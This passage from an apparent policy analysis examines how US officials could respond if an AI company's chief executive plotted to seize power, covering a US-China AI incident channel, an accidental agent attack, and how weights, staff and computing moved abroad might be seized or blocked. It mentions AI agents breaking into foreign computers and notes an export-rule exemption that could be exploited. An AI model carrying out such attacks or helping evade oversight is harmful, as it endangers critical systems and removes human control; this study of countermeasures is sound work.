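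The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the US government relies on voluntary reports, it may have little to share.

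Nothing suggests that the channel was working by early December. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November that the next dialogue would cover shared testing methods and a direct alert line. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the two sides planned to meet on 27 November, but it is unclear what the meeting produced. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement mentions this. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, said the Nvidia scandal had probably reduced the chance of safety talks because Beijing no longer knows whom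 to talk to.

Even a working channel would be awkward for Washington to use during a plot. If a company's agents attacked Chinese systems, Washington would want to say quickly that it had not ordered the attack. To be believed, it might have to admit that it had lost control of one of its most important companies.

### A company that moves abroad

If the chief executive saw the investigation coming and moved part of the company out of the country, American officials would need help from several governments.

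| What moves | Who would have to help | What they would do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | The host country | Arrest and extradite them | The United States has no extradition treaty with China, Russia or the United Arab Emirates |
| Model weights | Every country with a copy | Seize or seal the servers on the same day | Some copies may be unknown |
| Rented computing | The host country and the cloud provider's home country | Lock the accounts | American courts have little hold over a foreign provider |
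| The company's own data centre | The host country | Cut the power and network links | The host may want to keep it |
| Orders for new chips | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Stop sales, spare parts and repairs | Chips already installed keep running |

Prosecutors seeking extradition would be safer charging hacking or fraud, which most countries also punish, than seditious conspiracy. Extradition treaties usually exclude political offences, and a lawyer could argue that seditious conspiracy is one. Prosecutors could seek evidence abroad through the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Its members, about 80 countries, must preserve data for at least 60 days at another member's request and keep a contact on duty around the clock. China, Russia and the Emirates are not members. American law also lets judges order American cloud providers to hand over data they store abroad.

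Officials could have stopped some of the computing from leaving, but the newest export rule exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. Since 19 November, according to CNA, other companies have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule targets Chinese firms that rent chips abroad, so an American company under suspicion could use the exemption until the Commerce Department noticed and withdrew it.

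The supply of new chips is easier to control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies. He proposes a register that tracks each chip and an agreement that lets only countries with certified AI rules import the best ones. This plan could take years or decades to set up. It would help against a company that needed to grow abroad, but hardly at all against one that needed only a few weeks to seize power.

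Most of the countries where American companies have offices or rent computers are friendly to the United States, and a few phone calls might be enough to get the servers sealed. But if the chief executive chose a country that wanted his model, its government could demand a copy in exchange for shelter. The United States would then have to bargain with that government, threaten it or attack the servers.
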